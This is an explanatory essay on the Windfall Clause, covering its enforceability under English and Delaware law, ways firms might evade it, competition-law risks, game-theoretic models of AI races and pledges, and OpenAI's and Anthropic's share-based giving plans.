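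A breach before the windfall is harder to deal with. Suppose the firm breaks a promise not to sell its technology to a company not bound by the clause, and the technology earns trillions years later. On the day of the sale, the distributor has lost only a chance of being paid. English courts can put a value on a lost chance, but they ignore one that amounts to "remote speculation". If the windfall is ten years away and has a 5% chance, the distributor's loss is about $85 billion, using the $1.7 trillion figure above. A judge who found it far-fetched that one product could earn 1% of world output might award nothing. The distributor would have to prove otherwise, probably with evidence that only the firm holds.

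The distributor could also ask for specific performance, a court order to do what was promised. English judges do not grant this to someone who gave no consideration, even if the firm signed a deed. They also refuse it where damages are adequate, which is often the case when the promise is to pay money. A judge could therefore refuse the order on that ground, but award very little in damages because the windfall is too speculative.

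An English court also will not order a firm to break its contract with an innocent third party, so a company that bought the technology in good faith could keep it. The Delaware principle that protected Kinder Morgan could similarly protect an innocent buyer against the distributor, although it could also help the distributor against the firm's shareholders.

### When breaking the promise pays

Weak remedies encourage efficient breach, which is breaking a contract because that costs less than performing it. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract* notes that sophisticated businesses tend to treat breach as an option they can pay for, while ordinary people see a contract as a moral commitment.

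Suppose a firm owes $488 billion this year and has a 90% chance of losing in court. If it refuses to pay, it can expect to lose

0.9 × $488 billion = $439 billion,

plus its legal fees and any other costs of the dispute. Refusing is cheaper if those other costs are less than about $49 billion. Even with a 99% chance of losing, the firm could spend up to $4.9 billion on the dispute and still come out ahead on average.

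The temptation is greater if one case settles the matter for good. At a discount rate of 10%, payments of $488 billion a year forever are worth about $5 trillion today. A 10% chance of escaping them all is worth about $500 billion.

This calculation leaves out several things that would discourage a breach. Customers and staff might leave, and a court might order the firm to pay interest and the distributor's legal fees. A government that had held back because of the clause might impose a special tax or seize the firm's assets. These losses could be small relative to the firm and still make a breach unprofitable. If the firm earns $5 trillion a year, a permanent loss of 1% of its profit would cancel the gain from a 10% chance of escape. But directors who preferred to keep the promise might lose their positions. One commenter on Bridge's first post expected shareholders to replace the board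 if a breach was more profitable.

Economists defend efficient breach when the party that breaks the contract can fully compensate the other side and still be better off. A firm that withheld a windfall payment would gain only if it did not fully compensate the public, so the public would lose whatever the shareholders gained.

### Possible repairs

The contract could name a panel of experts to value the distributor's loss, so that a sceptical judge would not set the amount. Courts rarely overturn such valuations. But the firm would help choose the panel and would prefer people who doubted a windfall was coming. It would also know more than any panel about its own technology, and could break the contract when it thought the experts' estimate was too low.

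Another option is an agreed basis clause, in which both sides accept that a windfall is a realistic possibility. The firm could not then argue in court that the distributor's loss was remote speculation. However, English courts refuse to enforce terms that impose a penalty out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest, and a judge might consider billions of pounds for a lost chance to be such a penalty. The clause might also help a shareholder challenging the directors, since their defence depends on the windfall being unlikely. The clause would be consistent with that defence if the parties agreed on a small but real chance, such as 2%, but it would need careful wording.

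A court is more likely to order specific performance of a promise of shares, because English courts regard some shares as unique. Shares that anyone can buy on a stock exchange would not qualify, so a listed company would need to create a special class. Bridge explains that in England this usually takes 75% of shareholder votes. A new class would also need shareholders' consent in Delaware.

If the firm handed over the shares at signing, much of the difficulty would be avoided, since the distributor would not have to sue for them later. The distributor would also have some protection if the firm moved its best technology to another company and gave its shareholders shares in that company. The distributor would receive some of those shares too, unless its class of shares had no right to them. However, existing shareholders would give up part of the company immediately, even if the windfall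 never came.

### Ways around the clause

A well-advised firm might be able to avoid paying without openly breaking the contract, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways it could try. Moving profits to a subsidiary is fairly easy to prevent, because the formula already counts subsidiaries' income and the clause can bind the parent company. Paying the money out as dividends first should not work either. Delaware companies may pay dividends only from what is left after allowing for their debts, which would include a binding windfall payment. In England, the contract could define profit as the amount before any payment to shareholders.

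The firm might instead sell its technology to a company that has not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the firm would owe a share of it. Under their formula, a sale could increase the amount owed. Profits of $5 trillion a year for ever are worth about $50 trillion today at a 10% discount rate. If the firm received that $50 trillion as profit in one year, it would owe about a third of it, whereas it would owe a tenth of the profits if they arrived annually.

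That answer assumes a sale at full value, after everyone has recognised what the technology is worth. A commenter on Bridge's first post described how a sale could happen earlier. In this scenario, a large shareholder privately believes that one part of the firm has a 30% chance of producing a windfall, and pushes the firm to sell that part to an outside company for shares in the buyer. The firm then passes those shares on to its own shareholders. They keep their claim on the future profits, but the company earning those profits owes the distributor nothing. The recorded price may be too low to trigger a payment, and the distributor would have to prove what the business was really worth.

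Other methods would reduce the firm's reported profit. Shareholders could own the technology through a separate company and charge the AI firm such a high licence fee that it made no profit. The firm could also buy assets from its shareholders at inflated prices. Bridge thought this would be obvious bad faith, because shareholders were unlikely to own anything worth so much.

No drafter can anticipate every way to evade the clause, so it would also depend on a general duty to act in good faith. American law implies such a duty in business contracts. English judges have traditionally been hostile to it, although some recent decisions require parties to be faithful to their agreed purpose. Bridge recommends stating the purpose at the start of the contract, adding both general and specific duties of good faith, and banning particular transactions outright. A specific duty could, for example,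 require the firm to give the distributor a day's notice before transferring technology in exchange for shares, so that the distributor has time to ask a court to stop the transfer. An English firm could also choose Canadian law, which treats good faith as a general principle of contract.

Even if the contract is carefully worded, the firm and the distributor can still agree to change it, much as OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns when it restructured. The distributor must therefore be independent of the firm.

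### If several firms sign together

Companies that adopt a windfall clause jointly also risk breaking competition law, which forbids rivals to coordinate in ways that distort the market. In Britain, a company could break the law even without a formal agreement, by publicly announcing plans that make its future conduct more predictable to competitors. The authorities can fine an offender up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the offending agreement is void.

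Bridge considers a finding against the clause unlikely, since firms have other reasons to sign, such as goodwill. But a regulator might argue that payments would leave less money for research, or that a firm nearing a higher bracket would have reason to limit its output. British law exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress if they meet other conditions, such as giving consumers a fair share of the benefit. However, the regulator has usually interpreted progress narrowly and has not counted benefits such as better public health.

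A successful firm might welcome an adverse ruling. If it earned $5 trillion on turnover of $10 trillion, the maximum fine would be $1 trillion, or about two years of payments under the clause. After that it would owe nothing. The government might also want the clause gone so that it could tax the profits itself.

Bridge suggests that firms avoid publicising their signatures or urging rivals to follow, and that they ask the regulator for advice beforehand. But good publicity is one of the main reasons for a firm to sign, so keeping quiet would weaken the incentive. The distributor also could not offer publicity as its side of the bargain. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has accepted that companies can cooperate on social responsibility without harming competition, but this does not exempt a windfall clause from competition law.

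### A firm rich enough to defy the courts

The AI researcher Jan Leike doubted that any windfall clause could be drafted well enough to hold a firm with so much to gain by escaping it. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (2020), he imagined a firm earning $11 trillion a year that could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid one year's payment. If the clause had cost $10 million to write, the firm could spend a million times that amount fighting it.

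Leike found no precedent for a legal contest in which one side outspends the other by a million to one. When American states sued the tobacco companies and won $206 billion over 25 years, the states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion. At a million to one, the tobacco companies would have spent $8,000. In the "McLibel" case, two activists spent about £30,000 defending themselves against McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million dollars. The activists lost, and McDonald's had still outspent them by less than a thousand to one.

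Leike's figures assume that the clause takes everything above $1 trillion, as Bostrom's version did. Under the 2020 brackets, with GWP at $120 trillion, the firm would owe about $2 trillion and have less reason to fight. The distributor could also spend far more on a lawsuit than it had spent on drafting. A firm earning 1% of today's GWP would already be paying the distributor $10.8 billion a year, more than the $8 billion in fees from the tobacco litigation. Lawyers might also work for a share of the winnings. Extra legal spending also helps less and less, as someone replying to Leike pointed out, because the evidence and the judge matter more once both sides have excellent lawyers.

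A more serious worry, which O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, is that a firm this powerful might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses or lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts in stable countries, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI system that would help the firm in litigation. None of this would help if the government took the firm's side. The British Parliament, for example, could pass a law cancelling the contract.

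A distributor that won its case would still need the state to seize the firm's assets if the firm refused to pay. A state able and willing to do that could probably also collect a tax. The clause would be most useful where the courts still worked but politicians could not agree on a tax, or would not send the revenue abroad.

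## Whether competing firms would sign, and what signing does to a race

A distributor can enforce a clause in court only against a firm that has signed it, and a firm in a close race may fear that signing would help its rivals. But Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argued in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a clause would make the race safer, and that firms would gain enough from the extra safety to want to sign. Safety was a new reason to want a clause, since O'Keefe and colleagues had designed it mainly to share money.

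### A race in which caution costs time

Bova and colleagues started from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016). In the model, *n* firms compete to be the first to build an extremely powerful AI. Each firm's capability *c*, meaning its talent, money and other resources, is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each firm chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow the firm down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the firm with the highest score wins.

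If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing firm gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the firm's enmity, meaning how much it minds losing. A disaster leaves every firm with 0. At *e* = 0 a firm does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of rivalry between countries, gives the loser a similar payoff when there is no disaster, but calls the amount subtracted the winner's advantage.

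Suppose two firms are racing, *e* is 0.5, and the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by 0.2. If the leader takes full precautions, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.8. The follower then expects a payoff of almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 for losing. The leader must therefore cut its own safety to stay ahead, which tempts the follower to cut further. This continues until the follower no longer gains by overtaking. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower gets 0.5*s* by losing and *s* − 0.2 by overtaking, and the two are equal at *s* = 0.4. The leader therefore wins with a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

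In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is at least as large as *e*, so close races are more dangerous. When μ is 2 and *e* is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 23%, averaged over all possible leads between two firms.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger grows with enmity and usually with the number of firms. It shrinks as μ rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. They also found that knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. In the same two-firm race, the chance of disaster is zero if neither firm knows either's capability, 19% if each knows only its own, and 23% if each knows both.

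### What a pledge changes

Bova and colleagues added two quantities. The pledged share τ is the part of the windfall that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, *e*_wc, measures how much firms dislike the way the money is spent. At 0 they value the donations as highly as winning and keeping the money, and at 1 they consider them as bad as a disaster. If there is no disaster, the payoffs are

winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − *e*_wc)

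loser: (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *e*_wc).

The donated part is worth the same to both, so the difference between winning and losing falls from *e* to (1 − τ)*e*. A firm that pledges half its windfall halves that difference. The follower then has less to gain by cutting safety, and the leader can afford to be more careful. The leader's safety becomes

*s* = Δ(1 − τ*e*_wc) ÷ ((1 − τ)*e*),

up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.2 and a donation enmity of 0.2, a pledge of half the windfall raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72.

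| Share of windfall pledged | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 18% | 0.47 | 53% | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Every pledge in the table leaves both firms better off than no pledge. The leader gives away part of its profits but is much more likely to earn them. Its best choice is a pledge of 65.2%, the smallest that brings full safety.

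The 18% row shows roughly the rate a firm earning a tenth of world output would owe under the 2020 formula. At that rate the chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 53%, so the Windfall Clause as O'Keefe and colleagues sketched it would do little to slow a race, even if the model is right.

### When every firm gains by signing

Firms might sign before they know who is ahead, then learn each other's capabilities. Two of them could turn out to be almost equally capable, so only a pledge of the whole windfall guarantees full safety. Under that pledge, each firm gets 1 − *e*_wc, whoever wins.

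Without a clause, average safety in the two-firm race is 0.77 and each firm has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is

0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.58.

Both firms therefore gain by pledging everything if their donation enmity is below about 0.42. This only requires them to regard the donations as a little better than a rival's victory.

The condition becomes easier to meet as the race becomes more dangerous. With five firms, the average chance of disaster is 45% and the expected payoff without a clause is 0.33. The firms would then sign at any donation enmity up to 0.67. Since a rival's victory counts as 0.5, they would accept even some donations they disliked more than losing, because a race without a clause is so likely to end in disaster. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous to collect signatures, since the negotiations might fail.

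A firm might still hope that its rivals would sign while it stayed out. Bova and colleagues prevent this with an assurance contract, under which the clause takes effect only once every competitor has joined. But this gives every competitor a veto, including any that cares little about safety or answers to a foreign government. It also makes the clause an open agreement among rivals, which Bridge advised firms to avoid because of competition law.

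### Whether the leader would stay

Bova and colleagues also asked whether firms would want to leave a clause once they knew each other's capabilities. They compared an early clause with a late one, which the firms negotiate once they know who is ahead. A late clause can be smaller, because the firms can pledge just enough for full safety, such as the 65.2% in the table. The leader will accept some late clause if donation enmity is at most 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without a clause. This limit is never below 0.5 and is often higher than the limit for an early clause. They concluded that firms would rarely want to withdraw.

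The conclusion doesn't follow, because the late clause that a leader would accept may be much weaker than the early one it signed. By the paper's own formula, a leader prefers a clause to none only if τ*e*_wc is no more than 1 − *s*, meaning that the value it loses by donating doesn't exceed the risk of disaster that the clause removes. In the two-firm race, with the whole windfall pledged and a donation enmity of 0.2, the leader wants to keep the clause only if its lead is 0.4 or less. Two random firms are further apart than that 64% of the time.

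Most of those leaders are so far ahead that they would have taken full precautions anyway, so their withdrawal would not affect safety. In the remaining cases, the chance of disaster would be below 20%. But the public would lose the entire donation. The follower would like the clause to continue, but the leader has to pay. A clause that works well as a safety measure may still need a court to enforce the donation.

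### What the results depend on

The model assumes that every firm would lose everything in a disaster and that the firms know this. An executive who thinks the company's AI is already safe would see the pledge as a pure loss. Bova and colleagues also assume that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster. But Nvidia, the company now closest to a windfall, earns its money by selling chips to the firms in the race.

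Firms in Bova and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is high, the firms do not race forever, because each has reason to pause and can expect its rival to want the same. When the risk is low, they may never stop racing. Firms may therefore restrain themselves without a clause in the same races where Bova and colleagues expect one to be most attractive. Secrecy also has a different effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond.

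Gan's 2026 paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives some support to the idea that a smaller prize would slow the race. In its model, three AI developers speed up because each wants the commercial prize and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and 4.1% if a common rule sets their pace. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap, or 65% when averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed. In a scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the averaged figure is 44%. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the developers would choose a fast race, so these results can't show how much real companies care about the prize. A windfall clause would also have to take most of the prize to come close to removing the contest.

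People may not respond to the payoffs as the equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. If a clause made losing less damaging, a lagging firm might be less likely to choose unsafe development, but the experiment did not test this.

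### If the chief executive controls the donations

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and the losers feel the same about the donations. One critic of the clause thought this unlikely if the winning firm's chief executive could choose who received them. A chief executive may own a few per cent of an ordinary company, or perhaps 10% as a founder, and has a claim to only that share of the profits. The 2020 clause could put almost half of an enormous profit into a charitable fund. The chief executive couldn't spend the fund on luxuries, but very rich people often care more about politics and causes, so controlling it might be nearly as good for them as owning the money.

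The clause would then increase the reward for winning. It would also make losing worse. A defeated executive with a diversified portfolio probably owns some of the winner's shares, and the clause would reduce what those shares pay. The money might go to causes the executive opposes, and executives who disagree about politics might race harder to prevent that.

The effect also appears in the two-firm example. Suppose the firms pledge half the windfall, the winner values its own donations as highly as profit, and the loser considers those donations 70% as bad as a disaster. The winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 0.4, a wider gap than with no clause. The leader's safety falls from 0.40 to 0.33.

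One reply is that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed distributors that the firm would not control. The critic answered that no firm had set up a binding trust of this kind, and that management would heavily influence its design. Board oversight might not help much, because many technology founders hold shares with extra votes or have friends on the board.

Another proposal is to let shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. This would take the decision away from the chief executive, unless the chief executive was also a large shareholder. But shareholders who already give to charity could reduce their other gifts by the same amount, leaving them in the same position as without the clause. The donations would also go to recipients that shareholders prefer, which does little to serve the clause's aim of benefiting everyone.

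The best fix is for all the firms to name the same recipients before anyone wins. Every executive would then know where the money would go, whichever firm won. This is close to what Bova and colleagues assumed, but the firms would have to agree on the recipients as well as the amount.

### Investors and new research

O'Keefe and colleagues worried that investors would prefer firms that had not signed. If only the more responsible firms signed, they would have less money to spend and be less likely to win the race.

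The handicap grows with the size of the pledge. Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion entirely because it might earn the $5 trillion a year in the 2060 example. The 2020 formula would take just under 10% of those profits, reducing the company's value to about $902 billion. To raise $50 billion, it would have to sell about 5.5% of its shares instead of 5%. With a pledge of 65.2%, it would have to sell more than 14%, and with a pledge of the whole windfall, it would have nothing of value to sell. The pledges that do most for safety in the model would therefore be the hardest for investors to accept. If every developer signed, investors could not avoid the pledge by switching developers, but they could still invest in chips or another industry.

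O'Keefe and colleagues would reduce the handicap by paying the distributor in shares that rank behind those of new investors. That helps the company raise money, but those investors still have the same reason to want a fast race. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

They are less worried about a loss of innovation, because the clause affects only extreme profits. They add that the public has paid for much of the basic research and training behind AI and deserves a return. New technology can also harm people who have no share in the profits, so the strongest possible incentive to innovate is not always best. But the clause takes a share of a firm's profit whether or not the firm has done harm, so it would slow a useful medical project as much as a reckless one with the same return.

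### What firms have signed since 2021

O'Keefe and colleagues expected firms to become less willing to sign as a windfall came closer, because the promise would cost them more. Experience so far is consistent with that, although firms were not quick to sign when a windfall looked remote either. No major AI company had committed to a windfall clause by 2025, the deadline in Metaculus' forecasting question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020). Forecasters had put the chance at 1%.

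Competing AI companies have been willing to sign joint commitments that are less demanding than a windfall clause. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and three other companies agreed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each developer still gains as much by going faster. In December, several of the same companies signed ten principles for responsible development, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Neither agreement requires the winner of the race to give up its profits.

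Companies and their founders have also promised money separately. Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged 80% of their own wealth, according to Fortune (2026), but a personal pledge does not bind the company. In October 2026, Anthropic itself pledged 5% of its shares to a fund that it will hold as a limited-liability company. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains that this structure gives the owner more control than a foundation would, and that Anthropic had not yet settled who would benefit. If other developers do the same, each will control its own giving, as the critic feared.

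OpenAI and Microsoft once signed a contract with a term that depended on a distant breakthrough. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. The term appeared to end in April 2026, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). A windfall clause could end the same way if its only parties were companies that preferred to renegotiate.

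Governments have had more success when a company needed something from them. California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI in return for letting it become a public benefit corporation, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. A state could ask for a windfall clause in the same way, but only while the company still needed its permission.

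## OpenAI's profit cap and the companies' pledges of shares

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer known to have set a written limit on its investors' profits. It introduced this cap in 2019, a year before the Windfall Clause appeared, and removed it in 2025. Since then, both OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed to share their wealth by giving away stock. A cap lets investors keep all profits up to a limit and none beyond it, while a gift of stock gives away the same fraction of profits whatever their size.

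### How the cap worked

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it set up a company that could take investors' money, with the nonprofit's board in control. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive returns up to a fixed limit, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, was 100 times their investment.

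A limit that high would rarely matter. An investor who put in $10 million would reach it only after receiving $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out when OpenAI announced the plan. That takes a return of about 58% a year for ten years, or 26% a year for twenty. Some people worried that the new company would be no different from other AI start-ups. OpenAI had already said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create far more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

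The 100-fold limit applied only to the first round, though many people thought it was a general rule. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collected the public evidence and found that by 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was describing the cap as "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors.

Suppose one investor put in $10 million with a cap of 100 times and another later put in $1 billion with a cap of six times. The first can receive at most $1 billion and the second at most $6 billion. If the company pays out $7 billion or less over its life, the nonprofit gets nothing. The nonprofit gets $43 billion, or 86%, if the company pays out $50 billion, and 99% if it pays out $700 billion.

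The nonprofit was therefore due none of the profits up to the caps and all of the profits above them, much as in Bostrom's version of the windfall clause. But OpenAI's caps depended on how much each investor had put in, so they could take effect at profits far below 1% of gross world product.

The caps may not have stayed fixed. *The Information* and *The Economist* reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the forum post appeared. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would rise to about 619 times after ten years. An investor whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would fall further below the cap each year, even if the stake made very large returns.

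The original cap would probably be limiting the earliest investors' returns by now. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion in 2019, its valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026 is more than 400 times as high. Even if later share sales had reduced an early investor's percentage stake by three-quarters, that stake would be worth more than 100 times what the investor paid.

### What the foundation received instead

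In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which can pay its investors without limit. The negotiations took 18 months and involved the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft held 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. At the company's valuation of about $500 billion, the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion.

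The foundation also kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. This gives it much more control than its 26% stake normally would, and more than the distributor would have under the Windfall Clause, which leaves the firm's owners in charge.

To partly compensate for the lost upside, the foundation received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares if a stated condition is met. OpenAI said that the foundation would get "significant" additional equity if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Starting from a valuation of $500 billion, OpenAI would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040, or higher still if it issues many new shares in the meantime.

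OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of shares or the price the foundation would pay for them. If the foundation can buy at ten times the 2025 share price, the warrant gains value gradually as the share price rises past that level. If it gets the shares free, the other owners lose a large sum as soon as the share price passes that level, so they would prefer it to stay just below. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid that kind of jump in what a firm owes.

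### Whether the nonprofit lost by the exchange

To compare the two arrangements, let *V* be the total amount the company ever pays to its owners, and *C* the sum of all the caps. If everyone with a cap collects in full before the nonprofit receives anything, the nonprofit gets *V* − *C* under the old arrangement, or nothing if *V* is smaller than *C*. Under the new one it gets 0.26*V*, leaving out the warrant. The two are equal when

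*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, so *V* = *C* ÷ 0.74.

The sum of the caps is not public. The table tries $500 billion and $1 trillion.

| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's take, caps of $500 billion | Nonprofit's take, caps of $1 trillion | Foundation's take with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $0 | $0 | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $0 | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
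| $1.25 trillion | $750 billion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion and $500 billion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With caps of $500 billion, the old arrangement is better for the nonprofit once the company pays out more than $676 billion, or $1.35 trillion with caps of $1 trillion. The warrant is unlikely to close the gap at the bottom of the table. Even if it raised the foundation's stake to 50%, the foundation would receive $5 trillion out of $10 trillion, at least $4 trillion less than under the old arrangement.

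OpenAI justified the change by pointing to competition. Altman told staff in May 2025 that a capped structure had made sense when one organisation seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. An investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival has little reason to accept a cap. If the cap had kept OpenAI from raising enough money, another company might have earned the enormous profits, and the nonprofit would have had no claim on them. The foundation can also sell its shares or borrow against them long before any windfall, and they pay something even if OpenAI is only moderately successful.

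Critics objected that the nonprofit was giving up the most valuable thing it owned. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the caps already gave the nonprofit a right to the vast majority of OpenAI's cash flows. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quoted this argument and agreed with its main point, but dismissed a projection that valued the company at $30.9 trillion. He wrote that most of the money OpenAI might make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. He also recalled that Altman once said OpenAI might capture nearly all future value, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

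Mowshowitz's argument is about averages, and a small chance of a huge payout can dominate an average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that OpenAI pays its owners $200 billion in total and a 10% chance that it pays them $10 trillion. With fixed caps of $500 billion, the nonprofit's expected take is

0.1 × ($10 trillion − $500 billion) = $950 billion.

With 26% of the shares it is

0.26 × (0.9 × $200 billion + 0.1 × $10 trillion) = $307 billion.

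Exchanging the profit caps for shares cuts the nonprofit's expected money by two-thirds but makes it more certain. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received nothing nine times out of ten, while with shares it receives at least $52 billion.

The result changes if the caps were rising by 20% a year. Caps of $500 billion in 2025 would reach $7.7 trillion by 2040. If the owners had collected nothing before then, a payout of $10 trillion would leave $2.3 trillion for the nonprofit. Its expected take would be $230 billion, less than the shares would bring. In that case the nonprofit had lost most of its potential gains before 2025, when the caps began to grow, and the recapitalisation was a reasonable trade for what remained. Outsiders cannot tell whether the critics are right about the size of the loss without knowing the total of the caps and the rule for raising them.

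They have a stronger case about whether such promises last. In 2019 OpenAI told the public that it was "legally and personally" committed to its mission, but said in the same passage that it might change the structure as the world changed. Its safeguards were fairly serious. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote on payouts to investors. But three of the eight directors then were OpenAI employees, and nobody outside the organisation had a contractual right to the excess profits. The public had to rely on the nonprofit's board and two state officials, who were willing to agree to different terms.

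### The offer of 5% to the US government

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Altman was proposing that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026). Deutscher (2026) described the talks with the Trump administration as being at an early stage, though Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI first raised the idea more than a year earlier. President Trump said such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing", but it may need an act of Congress.

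OpenAI's valuation was then $852 billion, so its 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion. Anthropic's 5% would have been worth $48.25 billion, and similar stakes in Google or Meta would have been worth even more. Divided among about 340 million Americans, OpenAI's contribution would be a one-time $125 per person. If the government kept the shares and they eventually paid annual dividends of 4% of their value, each person would get $5 a year, though OpenAI is not yet in a position to pay dividends.

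OpenAI had set out a related idea in a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which proposed a public wealth fund. This publicly owned pool of investments would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, including people who own no shares. The fund could invest in companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to decide how to provide the initial money. Each developer could give the fund 5% of its shares, but the fund would then depend on a handful of companies until it sold some of those shares and invested in other companies.

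If every leading company gave the same percentage of its shares, no developer would look worse to investors than its rivals, as it could if it pledged alone. That disadvantage was one of the main obstacles to a windfall clause. Chip makers and other suppliers would still be better off than developers unless they gave shares too.

Part of OpenAI's gift would come from its own foundation. If the company issued new shares to the government, every existing owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth, so a foundation stake of 26% would fall to 24.7%. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the government would receive shares worth $62.5 billion, about $16 billion of it from the foundation, a charity whose stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity. The government's shares would benefit Americans unless Congress decided otherwise.

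The reports leave open whether the government's shares would carry votes. Some federal stakes give the government power over company decisions. To win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel, U.S. Steel gave the White House a "golden share" that lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions. A government with a similar share in an AI developer could influence what the company builds. With ordinary shares, it would have a financial interest in companies it also regulates, and might hesitate to adopt a safety rule that lowered their value. A compulsory transfer of shares, which some members of Congress want, would raise the same problem.

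### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own pledge on October 18, 2026, a month before its shares began trading. Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), 5% of the company's shares go to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a set baseline. At the July valuation, the first 5% would be worth about $48 billion. By comparison, Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google holds 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

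The size of the later additions depends on how one reads the rule. Each step might require the company to grow by half of its size at the previous step, or by half of the original baseline.

| Company's value, relative to the baseline | Fund's stake if each step is 50% above the last | Fund's stake if each step is half the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% |
| 5 | 11% | 21% |
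| 10 | 15% | 41% |

The first reading is more plausible, because under the second the fund would own the whole company once its value reached 25 times the baseline. Under either reading, the stake grows with the company's success, a little like the rising brackets of the 2020 formula. But the additions are at the board's discretion, so only the 5% is firm.

Anthropic said the fund might, for example, make large donations to ordinary nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It mentioned workers who lose out because of AI as one concern, and said the $200 million it had already committed to studying and addressing the problem might not be enough. It ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. Three days later, the company had still not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive support, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share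 Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted.

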